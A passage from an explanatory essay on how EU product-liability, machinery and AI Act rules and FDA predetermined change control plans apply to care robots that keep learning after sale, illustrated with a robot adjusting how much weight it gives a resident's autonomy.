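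But the directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If a robot wrongly leaves a resident without her heart tablet and she has a stroke, she may have a claim. She probably has no claim if it violates her autonomy daily by calling the nurse whenever she refuses a vitamin. A manufacturer that thought only about liability would make its robot call the nurse too often.

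The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies before a robot reaches the market. It covers machines with powered moving parts, including a robot on wheels but not a talking tablet. From 20 January 2027, an outside body must assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned system that stops the robot from running into people would need this assessment, but one that ranks duties after someone refuses medicine probably wouldn't, because the danger comes from the missed medicine and not from the machine.

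The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems not take the machine beyond its defined task and space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and it must record data about its safety-related decisions. Where relevant, manufacturers must also design the machine to tell its operators what it is going to do and why. This is close to what Winfield's robot does, though the regulation doesn't specify whether the stated reason has to be the real one.

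Under the AI Act (2024/1689), a provider of a high-risk AI system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

For example, the rule could apply to the robot that lowers its weight for Sally's autonomy whenever she gives in to a reminder. If the provider documents that the weight can move between 0.75 and 1, and tests the robot across that range, the robot can adapt to Sally within those limits without a new assessment. A fall to 0.48, or a new duty that the provider hadn't described, would be outside the plan. However, a wide range would weaken the rule. A provider could ask for anything from 0 to 1, and the assessor would then have to insist on seeing how the robot behaves at 0.

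An amending law, described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), has postponed these duties. The table shows how the dates and coverage differ.

| Law | Care robots it covers | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | any robot sold in the EU, including its software | 9 December 2026, for newly released products |
| Machinery Regulation | robots with powered moving parts | 20 January 2027 |
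| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | for example, robots that infer emotions from a face or voice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk regulated products | for example, robots that are medical devices and need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

American law has a more detailed version of the AI Act's rule, but only for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it applies to sell a device. The plan lists the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

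FDA guidance from 2024 asks manufacturers to state whether a change will be the same on every device or vary with the place or the patient. Changes to Sally's weight would vary, so her manufacturer would have to explain in advance how it would test a robot that becomes slightly different in every home. How to test such a robot is a more useful question than whether it learns.

In both Europe and the United States, whether a robot counts as a medical device depends heavily on what the manufacturer says it is for. A robot sold to monitor or treat an illness may count as one, while a household companion that also mentions pills may not, even if it adapts to its owner in the same way and she relies on it just as much.
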